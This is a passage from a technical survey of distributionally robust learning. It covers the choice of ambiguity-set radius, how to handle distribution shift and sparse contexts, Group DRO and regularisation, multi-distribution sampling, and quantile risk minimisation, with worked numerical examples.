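The worst-case cost over a set can bound the true cost even when the set does not contain the true distribution. Guo (2026), in *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets for Data-Driven Decision*, builds sets for portfolio selection using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. In 4,000 simulated tasks, a set with a radius from the bootstrap (repeated resampling of the data) never contained the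 true distribution, yet the true cost of the chosen portfolio never exceeded the worst-case cost. The distances were numerical approximations, with an average error of about 25% in a small check, so the coverage may not be exactly zero. A learned radius achieved 95% coverage in the same tasks, but its portfolios were no better.

### The least cautious estimate for a given rate of failure

The results so far assume a KL set and adjust its radius. Van Parys and colleagues asked whether another way of estimating the risk of a decision would be better. They considered every continuous function that maps θ and p̂ to an estimate of R(θ; p), whether or not it involves a worst case.

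An estimate "disappoints" when the true risk is higher than the estimate. The pooled average loss of a fixed model disappoints about half the time, however large the sample, because its errors are equally likely to fall on either side. Van Parys and colleagues require the probability of disappointment to fall at least as fast as e^(−rn), up to factors that grow more slowly than exponentially, for every θ and every possible p. The learner chooses r. Among all the estimates that meet this requirement, they prove that one is the lowest everywhere, for every θ and every p̂:

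max_{p′ : D(p̂‖p′) ≤ r} R(θ; p′).

This is the worst case over a KL set with p̂ in the first position, the same order that Osama and colleagues use.

The proof first shows that if the estimate disappoints, p must lie outside the set, so D(p̂‖p) > r. The method of types then bounds the probability of a sample this far from p by (n+1)^k·e^(−rn), which falls at the required rate.

For the other half, suppose that a rival estimate is lower for some θ and some set of frequencies q. Moving the worst mix in the set around q slightly towards q gives a mix with divergence r′ < r. If the move is small enough, the risk under this new mix is still above the rival estimate. If the new mix is the true p, the probability of samples with frequencies close to q falls only as fast as e^(−r′n). The rival estimate is below the true risk on all of these samples, so it fails the requirement. KL divergence appears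 in the answer because D(q‖p) is the rate at which samples from p with frequencies near q become rare.

A second theorem extends the result to the θ that the learner chooses by minimising the estimate. In both theorems, the cost of each decision in each scenario is known, which for a learner with several contexts again means that the conditional risks are known.

The number r is a decay rate, not a confidence level. As data accumulates, the radius stays at r and disappointment becomes less likely, whereas at a fixed confidence level the radius would shrink. With ten contexts and r = 0.05 nats, the bound (n+1)^k·e^(−rn) guarantees 99% confidence only from about 1,560 samples on, although Agrawal's bound lowers this to about 430. At 3,000 samples, the probability of disappointment is below 10⁻³⁰, but the estimate is still about 0.3σ too high. Few learners would accept this overestimate in exchange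 for that much certainty if sampling error were their only concern.

The theorem also doesn't determine which radius to use for a 99% guarantee. It leaves out factors that grow more slowly than an exponential, and the difference between one and k − 1 degrees of freedom comes from such factors. At a fixed confidence level, the quadratic Pearson divergence, Σ_c (p̂(c) − p′(c))²/p̂(c), does as well as KL divergence in large samples.

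### When the mix changes after training

A set with a fixed radius still includes mixes other than p when the sample is very large, so it can protect against a lasting change in the mix, unlike a set that shrinks towards p. The theorem doesn't rely on this advantage.

Suppose the kiosk moves from a town where 10% of days are rainy to one where 30% are. With 100 days of records and the formula of Osama and colleagues, the 99% set includes mixes with up to 32% rain, so it happens to cover the new town. With 10,000 days of records in the same proportions, the owner knows the old climate much better, but the limit drops to 12% and the set no longer covers the new town.

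Kuhn and colleagues summarise a 2023 analysis by Jose Blanchet and Alexander Shapiro of how quickly the radius should shrink as the sample grows. They give 1/√n as the critical rate. If the radius shrinks faster, the method behaves like ERM in large samples. At the critical rate, the extra caution is about as large as the sampling error, and if the radius shrinks more slowly, the caution dominates. For a KL set, whose margin is proportional to √ε, the corresponding rate for ε is 1/n. The chi-square and Agrawal radii shrink at this rate. The original formula shrinks a little more slowly, so its margin grows from about 11 standard errors at 400 samples to 15 at 40,000, again with ten contexts. In all these cases the set converges to p, so with a large sample none of them protects the learner against a different mix.

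To cover both sources of error, the learner can add an allowance for the change. Let q now be the mix at deployment. Total variation satisfies the triangle inequality, so

TV(p̂, q) ≤ TV(p̂, p) + TV(p, q).

If the sampling error is at most τ₁ with probability β, and the mix changes by at most τ₂, a total-variation set with radius τ₁ + τ₂ contains q with probability at least β. If the limit τ₂ is also uncertain, the probability that the set misses q is at most the sum of the two failure probabilities. Guo uses the same rule for the Wasserstein distance to combine the error of a predictive model with the error from replacing its prediction with a finite list of scenarios.

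For ten contexts and 400 samples, τ₁ is 0.12, and an allowance of 0.10 for shift brings the total to 0.22. In the example with error rates of 5% and 20%, the worst mix moves 22 percentage points of weight from the common context to a rare one, which raises the error rate from 9.5% to 12.8%. With 40,000 samples, τ₁ falls to 0.012 and the worst-case error rate to 11.2%, but more data cannot bring that rate below 11% while the allowance for shift stays at 0.10.

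KL radii do not add up in this way. Suppose the records show 10% rainy days, the true share in the old town is 20%, and the share in the new town is 30%. The divergence from the records to the old town is 0.053 bits, and from the old town to the new one 0.037. A KL set around the records with the combined radius of 0.090 bits includes rain shares only up to 23.7%, so it excludes the new town, whose divergence from the records is 0.168 bits. No fixed multiple of the sum is always large enough either. If a context is rare under p, making it far rarer under q barely changes the divergence from p to q, but it adds much more to the divergence from p̂ to q if the context is common in the sample.

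A learner can still use a KL set for the sampling error, where it fits best, and total variation for the shift. The adversary picks any mix in the KL set and may then move a further share τ₂ of the weight. If the KL set contains p, the enlarged set contains q. For the kiosk, the two-context bound allows up to 22% rain, and allowing ten points for shift raises this to 32%. The enlarged set, unlike the original, never shrinks to less than ten points around the old climate.

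The learner can't calculate τ₂ from the training data, however, because that data comes from before the change. The learner needs other evidence, such as how much the mix has varied between towns or from year to year.

### When every mix is possible

A learner with no such evidence can allow every mix of the known contexts. The worst case is then always a single context, as with the minimax rule, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term.

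If a model's error rate is at most 8% in each of ten hospitals, it is at most 8% in every population that mixes patients from those hospitals, so the learner has to check ten numbers instead of infinitely many mixes. The mixes in a restricted set usually put weight on several contexts, as in the example above, where the common context kept 48% of the weight at 400 samples.

*Worst-case low-rank approximations* (Fries, Reichstein and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for principal component analysis, which summarises data by the few directions that capture most of its variance. In one of the paper's examples, the best direction for the pooled data captures none of the variance in one of two domains. The direction that maximises the worst-case share captures 36% of the variance in each domain, and therefore 36% in every mix of the two. The guarantee extends to any new domain whose covariance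 matrix is a weighted average of the original domains' matrices, even if its data differs in other respects.

They also tested a regret version of the method on measurements of carbon dioxide, water vapour and energy exchange between ecosystems and the atmosphere. Across 20 ways of dividing the world's regions into training and test regions, the worst-case share of variance captured in the test regions was typically 17% higher, in relative terms, than with pooled data. The average share in the training regions typically fell by 7.5%. The test regions were not guaranteed to be mixes of the training regions, so the theorem alone does not explain the 17% gain.

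### Bounds on the loss at deployment

Most theory on ambiguity sets bounds either the loss without shift or the worst loss over the whole set. A learner who deploys under one particular distribution cares about the loss under that distribution. *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts* (Li, Mao and colleagues, August 2026) derives bounds on this loss and compares ERM, DRO and a newer method called robust satisficing.

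Robust satisficing has no ambiguity set. The learner accepts an expected training loss up to a tolerance t above the lowest possible one. It then looks for the θ and the smallest number k_t such that, for every distribution P,

expected loss under P ≤ lowest training loss + t + k_t·(distance from P to the training data).

The number k_t is the method's "fragility", the rate at which the loss may rise as conditions move away from the training data.

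The bounds use the Wasserstein distance. Let W be the distance between the training and deployment distributions, and let L be the largest rate at which the loss of any model can change with the data. With high probability, the excess loss at deployment is at most

- ERM: L·W + G + sampling error
- DRO with radius r: L·max(W − r, 0) + Λ(r) + G + sampling error
- Robust satisficing: k_t·W + t + G + sampling error

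Here G is the lowest achievable loss in training minus the lowest achievable loss at deployment, and may be negative. Λ(r) is the penalty for caution, the amount by which the worst-case loss within distance r exceeds the ordinary loss, for the model that is best in training. The sampling error is of order 1/√n in all three bounds. Under DRO, only the part of the shift beyond r harms the learner. Robust satisficing lowers the harm per unit of shift, since k_t is never larger than L.

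The bounds also apply to mixes of contexts. If all contexts are a distance of one from each other, the Wasserstein distance between two mixes is their total variation distance, and L is the largest difference between any model's conditional risks in two contexts. In the earlier example, the risk is θ² in context A and (θ − 1)² in context B, with θ between 0 and 1. Context A makes up 90% of the training mix and 60% of the deployment mix, so W is 0.3, L is 1 and G is −0.15. The table leaves out sampling error.

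| Method | θ | Mixture regret at deployment | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| DRO, r = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.13 |
| DRO, r = 0.3 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.09 |
| DRO, r = 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Robust satisficing, t = 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Robust satisficing, t = 0.16 | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The best radius equals the size of the shift. A larger radius adds caution without covering anything the learner needs. In this example, the bound greatly overstates the harm from that extra caution. At r = 0.6 the bound has more than tripled, while the actual regret has risen only from 0 to 0.01.

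DRO's bound is lower than ERM's here only because the ERM solution is less sensitive than the worst model in the class. The ERM solution's conditional risks differ by 0.8, so each unit of radius adds 0.8 to the bound and removes 1. In an example from Li and colleagues, these two amounts are equal. The loss is |1 − xz|, the decision x lies between 0 and 1, and z is always 1 in training. For any radius below 1, DRO chooses x = 1, as ERM does, and its bound is never lower than ERM's. Robust satisficing with a tolerance of 0.6 chooses x = 0.4. This reduces the loss from 2 to 0.2 if z rises to 3, but raises it from 0 to 0.6 if z stays at 1.

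To compare the methods fairly, Li and colleagues give both the same partial information about the shift. If the learner knows the size of the shift but not its direction, DRO can use that size as its radius. The natural tolerance for robust satisficing then adds about as much to its bound as the radius adds to DRO's, but the robust satisficing bound also has a term k_t·W, so DRO has the smaller bound. If the learner knows the direction but has to guess the size, robust satisficing has the smaller bound when the guess is far too small. It is sufficient that the guessed shift is at most 1 − k_t/L times the true shift. For instance, if k_t is half of L, a guess of at most half the true shift is sufficient.

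Their simulations mostly agree. They used an inventory problem with two products, in which running out of the second is more costly. When only the size of the shift was known, DRO generally had lower losses than robust satisficing, which did worse than ERM overall. When the direction was known and demand rose mainly for the second product, robust satisficing could beat DRO if the guessed size was much too small, and DRO did better if it was too large. When demand rose mainly for the first product, both methods protected the wrong one. Robust satisficing then got worse quickly as the guessed size grew, and DRO did so when it was far too large.

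In a larger problem with ten shops, the results also depended on the price of ordering in advance. When advance orders were cheap and the rise in demand was overestimated, DRO overstocked so much that it cost more than ERM. When advance orders were expensive, DRO could cost less than robust satisficing. Neither DRO nor robust satisficing is a safe default, and both depend on information about the shift that the training data doesn't contain.

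### Learning the radius from past tasks

If the learner has faced similar problems before, it can estimate the radius from them. Guo trains one model to predict the distribution and another to predict how far off that prediction will be. The learner then corrects the predicted radius on separate calibration tasks, a procedure known as split conformal calibration:

1. For each of T calibration tasks, subtract the predicted radius from the actual distance between the predicted and true distributions.
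2. Sort these differences from smallest to largest.
3. For a confidence level β, take the difference in position (T+1)·β, rounded up.
4. Add it to the predicted radius for the new task.

The resulting set contains the true distribution with probability at least β, whatever the quality of the two models. This requires only that the new task be exchangeable with the calibration tasks, meaning that all orders of the tasks are equally likely.

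The same recipe could set how large a change in the mix of contexts to allow for. A hospital network could measure the total variation distance between each past training set's context frequencies and those later seen in use. With 19 past changes and no predictive model, the 95% radius is the largest change so far. With fewer than 19, the rule gives an infinite radius, so the network would have to allow every mix.

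In August 2026, Guo tested what happens when the new tasks differ from the calibration tasks. One version of the set used a conditional RealNVP, a neural network that predicts a whole distribution from side information. A simpler version ignored the side information and centred the set on the empirical distribution. Both aimed at 95% coverage. A third version added a safety margin to the radius of the neural-network set. Each condition had 1,000 tasks.

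| Condition | Empirical centre | Neural network | Neural network with margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side information within the training range | 95.3% | 94.7% | 99.1% |
| Unseen low values | 95.5% | 91.0% | 97.6% |
| Unseen high values | 95.5% | 76.2% | 95.6% |
| Deliberately misspecified model | 68.9% | 19.4% | 33.2% |

These figures again rest on a numerical approximation to the distance, but the drop from 94.7% to 19.4% is far too large for approximation error to explain. The calibration worked where its condition held, but outside the training range the neural network's predictions became worse and its radius did not grow enough to compensate. The simpler method was more reliable and led to slightly better decisions, with an average regret of 0.00216 against 0.00237 for the neural network.

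Better calibration did not improve decisions in Guo's stock problem either. The Wasserstein penalty adds the same amount to the cost of every stock level, so the radius changes the reported worst-case cost but not the chosen stock level. A well-calibrated set can therefore give the learner a more reliable estimate of the cost without improving its decision.

An adaptive radius can recover from a shift if the learner finds out afterwards how far off its sets were. On one simulated sequence of 1,500 steps with an abrupt change, Guo's fixed radius covered the true distribution at 59.3% of the steps and never recovered. A rule that kept adjusting the radius covered it at 94.9% of the steps and returned to its target coverage 123 observations after the change.

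## What if the risk inside each context is also poorly estimated?

A confidence set for p accounts for error in the context frequencies, but not for error in the risks weighted by those frequencies, which Osama and colleagues estimate from each context's n_c samples. The error in the risk estimates is largest in rare contexts, whose weights the method can raise the most.

### Ten scans compared with 360

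Suppose a hospital network has 400 scans, 360 from one large hospital and 10 from each of four small ones, and a fixed model has a true error rate of 20% at every hospital. The standard error of the estimated error rate is √(0.2·0.8/n_c), where n_c is the number of scans from hospital c. This is 2.1 percentage points for the large hospital and 12.6 for a small one. If the model misreads exactly 20% of the sample from each hospital, the 99% Wilson interval for the error rate runs from 15% to 26% for the large hospital and from 4% to 60% for a small one.

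Under ERM this hardly matters, because each small hospital has a weight of 2.5% and contributes 2.5% of the variance of the overall estimate. At 99% confidence, the confidence set of Osama and colleagues allows one small hospital's weight to rise to 14.7%, and its ten scans then contribute 54% of the variance.

Taking a maximum makes the estimation problem worse because it favours contexts whose samples happened to be difficult. In this example, the true error rate is 20% at every hospital, but the highest observed rate among the four small hospitals averages 33%. Group DRO would concentrate on whichever small hospital happened to have the most difficult sample.

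### Dividing the failure probability

A guarantee on the overall risk has to cover both kinds of error. Suppose the confidence set misses p with probability at most δ₀, and R_c exceeds its estimate by more than a margin m_c with probability at most δ_c. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ₀ − Σ_c δ_c,

R(θ; p) ≤ max_{p′ : D(p̂‖p′) ≤ ε} Σ_c p′(c)·(R̂_c(θ) + m_c).

If the loss lies between 0 and 1 and the learner fixed the model before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality gives a valid margin:

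m_c = √( ln(1/δ_c) / (2n_c) )

For 99% confidence overall, the learner could allot 0.5% to p and 0.1% to each of the five hospitals. The margin is then 9.8 points for the large hospital and 58.8 for each small one. Dividing the 1% adds little to the margins, since a small hospital's margin would still be 48 points if the learner allotted the whole 1% to it.

If the observed error rate is 20% at every hospital, every mix has an estimated risk of 20%. A confidence set for p alone therefore gives an upper limit of 20%, with no margin. The joint guarantee gives 43%, because the worst mix raises the small hospitals' combined weight from 10% to 27%. Exact binomial limits would lower the 43% to about 39%, but a much better guarantee isn't possible with ten scans.

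These margins are too small for a trained model, because the learner chose θ to make the same losses low. Valid margins must either hold for every θ at once or be computed from data not used to choose θ.

### The lowest risk looks too low

With excess risk, the learner must also estimate the lowest achievable risk in each context. For any fixed θ, the average loss on the sample is an unbiased estimate of R_c(θ). But the minimum average loss over all θ is, on average, lower than the lowest achievable risk, because the θ that minimizes it is chosen to fit that particular sample.

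In least-squares regression with d coefficients and noise variance σ², the lowest achievable risk in a context is σ², but the lowest training loss on its n_c samples averages σ²(1 − d/n_c). With five coefficients, that average is 0.986σ² for 360 samples and only 0.5σ² for 10.

If a model is the best one in both contexts, its true excess risk is zero in each. Its estimated excess risk still averages 0.014σ² in the large context and 0.5σ² in the small one. The confidence-set method would therefore give the small context extra weight, even though the model can't be improved there.

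Testing the fitted model on new data from the small context gives an estimate that is too high instead. If the inputs are normally distributed around zero, the average estimate is σ²(1 + d/(n_c − d − 1)), or 2.25σ² with 10 samples. In this simple case, the learner can remove the bias by dividing the sum of squared training errors by n_c − d instead of n_c, but neural networks have no correction this easy.

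### When the model fits all its training data

A model with ten coefficients can fit ten samples with zero training loss. A large neural network can reach zero loss in every context at once, and reweighting the contexts then no longer changes the training loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, proved that the weights used to reach that point don't matter either.

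Their simplest case is a linear model with squared error and more parameters than training examples. Each gradient step adds a linear combination of the training inputs to θ. The context weights change only the coefficients, so the total change in θ is still a linear combination of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one such combination fits every example. Every weighting that brings the training loss to zero therefore ends at the same θ as ERM. The argument also applies to the confidence-set method, because it trains by reweighting.

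Zhai and colleagues extended the result approximately to very wide networks. They also showed that regularisation has to be strong enough to lower training performance noticeably, or the final model stays close to the ERM one. *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (2021) points out that earlier demonstrations for neural networks had all used losses with exponential tails, such as cross-entropy. Zhai and colleagues' proof for squared error shows that the problem extends beyond such losses, although they leave open whether a specially designed loss could avoid it.

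Sagawa and colleagues had found in 2019 that stronger regularisation was a practical remedy. They tested it on the celebrity photographs and on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto land or water backgrounds. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images in Waterbirds show waterbirds on land. With standard settings, Group DRO classified every training image correctly but reached only 76.9% test accuracy in its worst group. A much stronger penalty on large weights raised this to 84.6%, and stopping training early raised it to 86.0%. Under ERM, the same two changes lowered worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 21.3% and 6.7% respectively, because a regularised model can't fit every example and ERM's errors fall first on the rare group.

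The penalty did not help on a language task, deciding whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another. Early stopping did help, and with it Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 77.7%, compared with 66.0% for ERM.

Even with the strong penalty, accuracy on Waterbirds fell by 15.4 points from training to test in the smallest group, compared with 1.0 point in the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore added C/√n_c to each group's training loss, where C is a constant chosen by validation. This term has the same form as the margin m_c. Adding it raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% and lowered average accuracy by about three points. When C was too large, the small groups improved but the large ones got worse.

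Later work supports the need for regularisation. *FairDropout* (2025) switches off the neurons that memorise individual examples, which raised worst-group accuracy on the celebrity photographs from about 45% to about 80%. *STaR-DRO* (2026) fine-tunes a three-billion-parameter language model with more weight on difficult groups. Stronger regularisation lowered the validation loss in every group and narrowed the gap between the best and worst groups from about 0.12 to 0.08. *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (2026) notes that reweighting can help early in training even though its effect disappears in the long run.

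However, regularisation can't replace missing data. *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) applies Group DRO to a set of lung scans that includes only five training examples of women with squamous cell carcinoma. On small datasets, updating the group weights quickly can concentrate nearly all the weight on one difficult group, so the method adds a KL penalty that keeps the weights closer to equal.

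In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) tested several methods with 800 training and 200 validation images. The rarest groups each had eight training images and two validation images. The researchers found that model selection became unreliable, which is expected with so few validation images. Suppose one model is right 90% of the time in the rare group and another 70%, with independent errors. On two validation images, the better model scores higher only 43% of the time, and the two tie 47% of the time.

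Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which adds artificially altered images to the training set, was the most consistent method in their tests. It generally did better than Group DRO, though they applied Group DRO to an already biased network instead of training with it from the start. The result fits Zhai and colleagues' theorem, since adding images, unlike reweighting, changes what the model has to fit.

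### Two-level ambiguity sets

Another response is to widen the ambiguity set. A two-level set has one ball around the context weights and another around the data in each context:

{ Σ_c p′(c)·Q_c : D(p̂‖p′) ≤ ε, and W(Q_c, P̂_c) ≤ ε_c for every c }

P̂_c is the empirical distribution of the samples from context c, Q_c is a candidate for the true distribution, and W is the Wasserstein distance. If every ε_c is zero, the set is the confidence set of Osama and colleagues. If the weights are also unrestricted, it is the set that Group DRO uses.

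*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) gives a general definition that allows other distances at either level. Jo, Kim and Chae prefer the Wasserstein distance for the data because a ball defined by D(Q_c‖P̂_c) contains only reweighted versions of the observed examples, such as the same ten scans with different weights. A Wasserstein ball also contains distributions in which the scans themselves look slightly different.

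If the loss changes by at most L per unit of distance, the worst case inside a context's ball is at most R̂_c(θ) + L·ε_c. Jo and colleagues set ε_c to ε/√n_c, so the extra term shrinks at the same rate as Sagawa and colleagues' adjustment. That adjustment can only shift weight between contexts, because C doesn't depend on θ. L does, so training against the worst case in the ball also favors models that are less sensitive to small changes in their inputs.

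This choice of radius is a tuning rule and doesn't correspond to a confidence level. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data*, cite a bound on the radius needed to contain the true distribution. For ten-dimensional data, the bound is proportional to n_c^(−1/10). Going from 10 to 360 samples shrinks it by only 30%, while 1/√n_c falls by 83%.

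Jo and colleagues tested their method on standard datasets and on versions in which the rare group changes. In one altered version, none of the blond men in the training photographs wear glasses, but all of those in the test photographs do. On that version, their method reached a worst-group accuracy of 72.1%, compared with 59.8% for Group DRO. On the three unaltered datasets, the gain was between 0.2 and 1.1 points. The inner balls therefore seem to help much more when a context changes than when its sample is merely small.

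Like most work on such sets, these experiments do not limit the context weights. Researchers also use two-level sets for the preference data that trains language models.

### An algorithm for uncertain groups

Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, replace the limit on each inner ball with a price γ for moving an example. Each round of training has four steps:

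1. For each training example, use gradient ascent to look for a nearby point with a high loss, after subtracting γ times the distance moved.
2. Average these penalised losses within each context.
3. Update the context weights as in Group DRO, using these averages as the losses.
4. Move θ a small step against the weighted gradient at the new points.

They tested this on census records of 47,621 people, predicting whether income exceeded $50,000. Race and income together defined six groups. The training data had equal numbers of people at each education level, while the test data kept the natural proportions.

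| Method | Average accuracy over groups | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7% | 8.2% |
| DRO without groups | 51.7% | 2.9% |
| Group DRO | 69.5% | 56.1% |
| Konti and colleagues | 71.5% | 61.3% |

Because income is part of the group definition, a model that gives everyone the same answer averages 50%, so the first two methods learned very little that improves this score. Most of the improvement comes from Group DRO. The inner balls add another five points in the worst group, about as much as results varied between the ten runs. Their advantage was clearer when the share of highly educated people in the test data varied from 10% to 90%. Worst-group accuracy with the inner balls then stayed between 60% and 63%, compared with about 40% to 45% for Group DRO.

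The theory allows a separate radius for each context, but the algorithm uses one γ for all of them. A context with 500 people therefore gets no more protection against sampling error than one with 30,000.

### When the data cannot leave its source

Liu and colleagues adapted the two-level set to federated learning, in which clients such as hospitals or companies train a shared model without handing over their data. Each client is a context, and nobody knows what mix of clients the model will serve.

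Their set allows every mix of clients, so only the inner balls can fail. If client c's ball misses its true distribution with probability at most β_c, and the clients' samples are independent, then every ball contains its client's true distribution with probability at least Π_c(1 − β_c). For 99% confidence with six clients, each ball can have about a 0.17% chance of missing.

When every ball contains its client's true distribution, the trained model's true risk is no higher than the computed worst case and no more than L·(2r + δ) below it. Here r is the largest ball radius and δ is the largest distance between any two clients' true distributions. More data allows a smaller r but does not change δ.

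In each round of the algorithm, BiDRO-FedAvg, the server draws a few clients with probabilities equal to the current weights and sends them the model. Each client updates the model several times on examples altered as in step 1 above, and the server averages the resulting models. The server then collects the losses of a random set of clients on a model from partway through the round and raises the weights of those with high losses. For convex losses, the optimisation error after T updates is of order T^(−3/8), plus a term for imprecision in altering the examples.

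They simulated demand in six markets, with 600 training samples from the first and only 25 from the last. At deployment the mix was reversed, so the market with 2.5% of the training data made up 60% of the deployment data. Conditions within five of the markets also changed. When every client took part in every round, the mean squared error was 0.0352 for ordinary federated averaging, 0.0148 for a method that guards only against bad mixes, and 0.0136 for BiDRO-FedAvg. Guarding against bad mixes therefore accounts for nearly all of the gain. When the mix stayed as it was in training, ordinary averaging had the lowest error, and BiDRO-FedAvg became the most accurate only once the mix had moved about halfway to the reversed mix.

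### Choosing where to sample

The most direct remedy is to collect more data from the contexts that have too little. Suppose the hospital network can afford 200 more scans. Drawing them at random would add about five per small hospital and lower the standard error there from 12.6 to 10.3 points. If the network instead takes 50 from each small hospital, the standard error falls to 5.2 points. The learner should then estimate p from only the original 400 scans, because the network chose how many new scans to take from each hospital.

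Theorists study this problem as multi-distribution learning. Haghtalab, Montasser and Qiao (2025), in *Sample-Adaptivity Tradeoff in On-Demand Sampling*, describe a learner that can request samples from any of k contexts. It wants a predictor whose highest error rate is at most ε above the best that any model in its class can achieve. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of samples it needs is of order

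(d + k)/ε².

The number d is the VC dimension of the model class, which is the largest number of inputs that its models can label in every possible combination. For a linear classifier with 100 weights and no intercept, d is 100.

The best known methods that fix all sample sizes in advance need about dk/ε² samples. With d = 100, k = 100 and ε = 0.05, that is 4 million, compared with 80,000 for a learner that adapts, again ignoring constants and logarithms. The adaptive learner needs far fewer because one model often works in many contexts. The learner can train on a mixture, check each context and then concentrate on those where the model fails. Training takes roughly d/ε² samples, and the checks take roughly k/ε².

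Every change of plan requires another round of data collection, which could take months if the samples are hospital scans. Earlier algorithms with the smallest sample size needed about log(k)/ε² rounds, or about 1,800 in this example. Haghtalab and colleagues reduced this to about √k, which is 10 before logarithmic factors. They also proved that, within a framework that covers most existing algorithms, the number of rounds must grow as a power of k.

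Far fewer rounds are enough if some model in the class makes no errors in any context. With r rounds, the algorithm needs about (d·k^(2/r) + k)/ε samples. For 100 contexts, four rounds reduce the factor multiplying d from 100 to 10, and about log k rounds bring the sample size down to the optimal (d + k)/ε. Each round trains a model on the current mixture, tests it in every context and raises the weights of the contexts where it fails. The final predictor is a majority vote of all the models.

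Their proof that some rounds are unavoidable uses contexts of unequal difficulty. Suppose that, out of 100 contexts, one takes d samples to learn, ten take d/10 each and the other 89 take d/100 each, but the learner doesn't know which is which. With three rounds, it can draw d/100 samples from every context, then d/10 from each of the eleven that remain unsolved, and finally d from the last one, for a total of about 3d. With only two rounds, it has to skip one of these steps, so it must draw either d/10 from each of the 100 contexts or d from each of the eleven unsolved ones. Either way, it needs more than 10d samples in total.

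Checking the error rate in each context takes many samples even when the contexts have a lot in common. In *Is Multi-Distribution Learning as Easy as PAC Learning*, Hanashiro, Shetty and Jaillet (2026) assume that one classifier is the best in every context and that the label noise stays below a fixed level. A learner with a single context then needs only about d/ε samples. With k contexts, checking still takes about k/ε² samples in total, unless d is so small that learning each context separately takes fewer. For example, to tell an error rate of 25% from one of 30%, the learner needs on the order of 400 samples in each context.

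The learner needs even more samples if the target is excess risk, because it must then come within ε of each context's lowest error rate without knowing that rate. Hanashiro and colleagues proved that this adds at least k√d/ε samples, up to constant and logarithmic factors. For d = 10,000 and ε = 0.05, that is about 2,000 more samples per context.

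## What if deployment brings contexts that were never observed?

Extra scans from ten hospitals make the risk estimates for those ten more precise but provide little information about an eleventh. Most of the guarantees so far cover mixes of contexts on the learner's list. A confidence set can give some weight to a listed context that has no samples, but it can't give any to a hospital that opens next year, because that hospital isn't on the list.

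To conclude anything about new contexts, the learner has to assume some connection between them and the observed ones. A common assumption is that both are independent draws from one distribution over all possible contexts. The set of possible contexts can then be infinite, and the observed contexts are a sample from it. The sample size that matters is the number of contexts, so ten hospitals with 40,000 scans each count as a sample of ten.

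### How many contexts a guarantee needs

Suppose a hospital network has finished training a model and then tests it at k further hospitals, chosen at random from all those that might use it. Let t be the 90th percentile of the model's risk across hospitals. A random hospital has a risk below t with probability at most 0.9, so all k do with probability at most 0.9^k. This bound is 5.2% for 28 hospitals and 4.7% for 29. After testing at 29 hospitals, the network can therefore be 95% confident that at least 90% of all hospitals have a risk no higher than the worst one it observed.

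The argument works for any distribution of risks, but higher percentiles need many more contexts, 59 for the 95th and 299 for the 99th. With ten hospitals, the worst observed risk is a 95% upper limit only for the 74th percentile. The network also has to test enough patients at each hospital to measure the risk there accurately. Because the percentile is based on the number of hospitals rather than patients, the 10% of hospitals above the 90th percentile might treat a third of all patients if they are the largest.

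The network can't save money by testing the model at the hospitals that supplied the training data. The calculation assumes that the network fixed the model before choosing the test hospitals, but training selects a model because its risk is low at the training hospitals. A model might recognise each training hospital's scanner and apply a rule that works only there. Its error rate could then be 2% at all 29 training hospitals and 20% everywhere else, and testing it on new patients from those 29 wouldn't expose the problem.

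Even choosing between finished models weakens the guarantee. If the network tests 100 models at the same k hospitals and keeps the best, the probability that at least one model stays below its own 90th percentile at all of them is at most 100·0.9^k. This bound falls below 5% only with 73 or more hospitals. Training a neural network amounts to choosing from far more than 100 models, so it is simpler to set some hospitals aside for testing.

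### Quantile risk minimisation

Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022), in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*, made the percentile itself the training objective. Their learner looks for

min_θ min{ t : P(R_c(θ) ≤ t) ≥ α },

where the probability is over the random draw of a context c. With α = 1, the inner minimum is the highest risk in any context that can occur. With α = 0.5 it is the median risk, which leads to the same model as minimising the average if every model's mean and median risk agree.

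For example, suppose risk is normally distributed across contexts, with a mean of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for model A, and a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.02 for model B. A has the lower median risk, but at the 90th percentile A's risk is 0.33 and B's is 0.28, so a learner with α = 0.9 chooses B.

In practice the learner has only one estimated risk per training context. Each step of training works as follows:

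1. Compute the model's average loss in every training context.
2. Centre a small bell curve on each of these values and average the curves, which gives a smooth estimate of the distribution of risks.
3. Find the α-quantile of this estimate.
4. Change θ slightly to lower it.

Without the smoothing, the estimate would give zero probability to any risk above the highest one in training. The bell curves extend past that risk by an amount that depends on their width. A rule of thumb sets that width, so the upper tail is largely an assumption.

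As α approaches 1, the learner puts more weight on the spread of the risks and favours models whose risk is the same in every context. Eastwood and colleagues simulated 1,000 contexts in which X₁ causes the outcome Y, and X₂ is Y plus noise whose size varies between contexts. X₂ predicts Y better overall, but is unreliable when its noise is large. As they raised α, the model's weight on X₂ fell towards zero, leaving X₁, whose relation to Y was the same in every context. They prove that, under certain conditions, a linear model with the same risk in every context, and the lowest such risk possible, has exactly the causal coefficients. One condition is that the causal model itself has the same risk in every context.

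Their main bound separates two errors. With high probability, the estimated α-quantile lies within ε₁ of the true quantile at level α − ε₂. More samples per context reduce ε₁, but only more contexts reduce ε₂.

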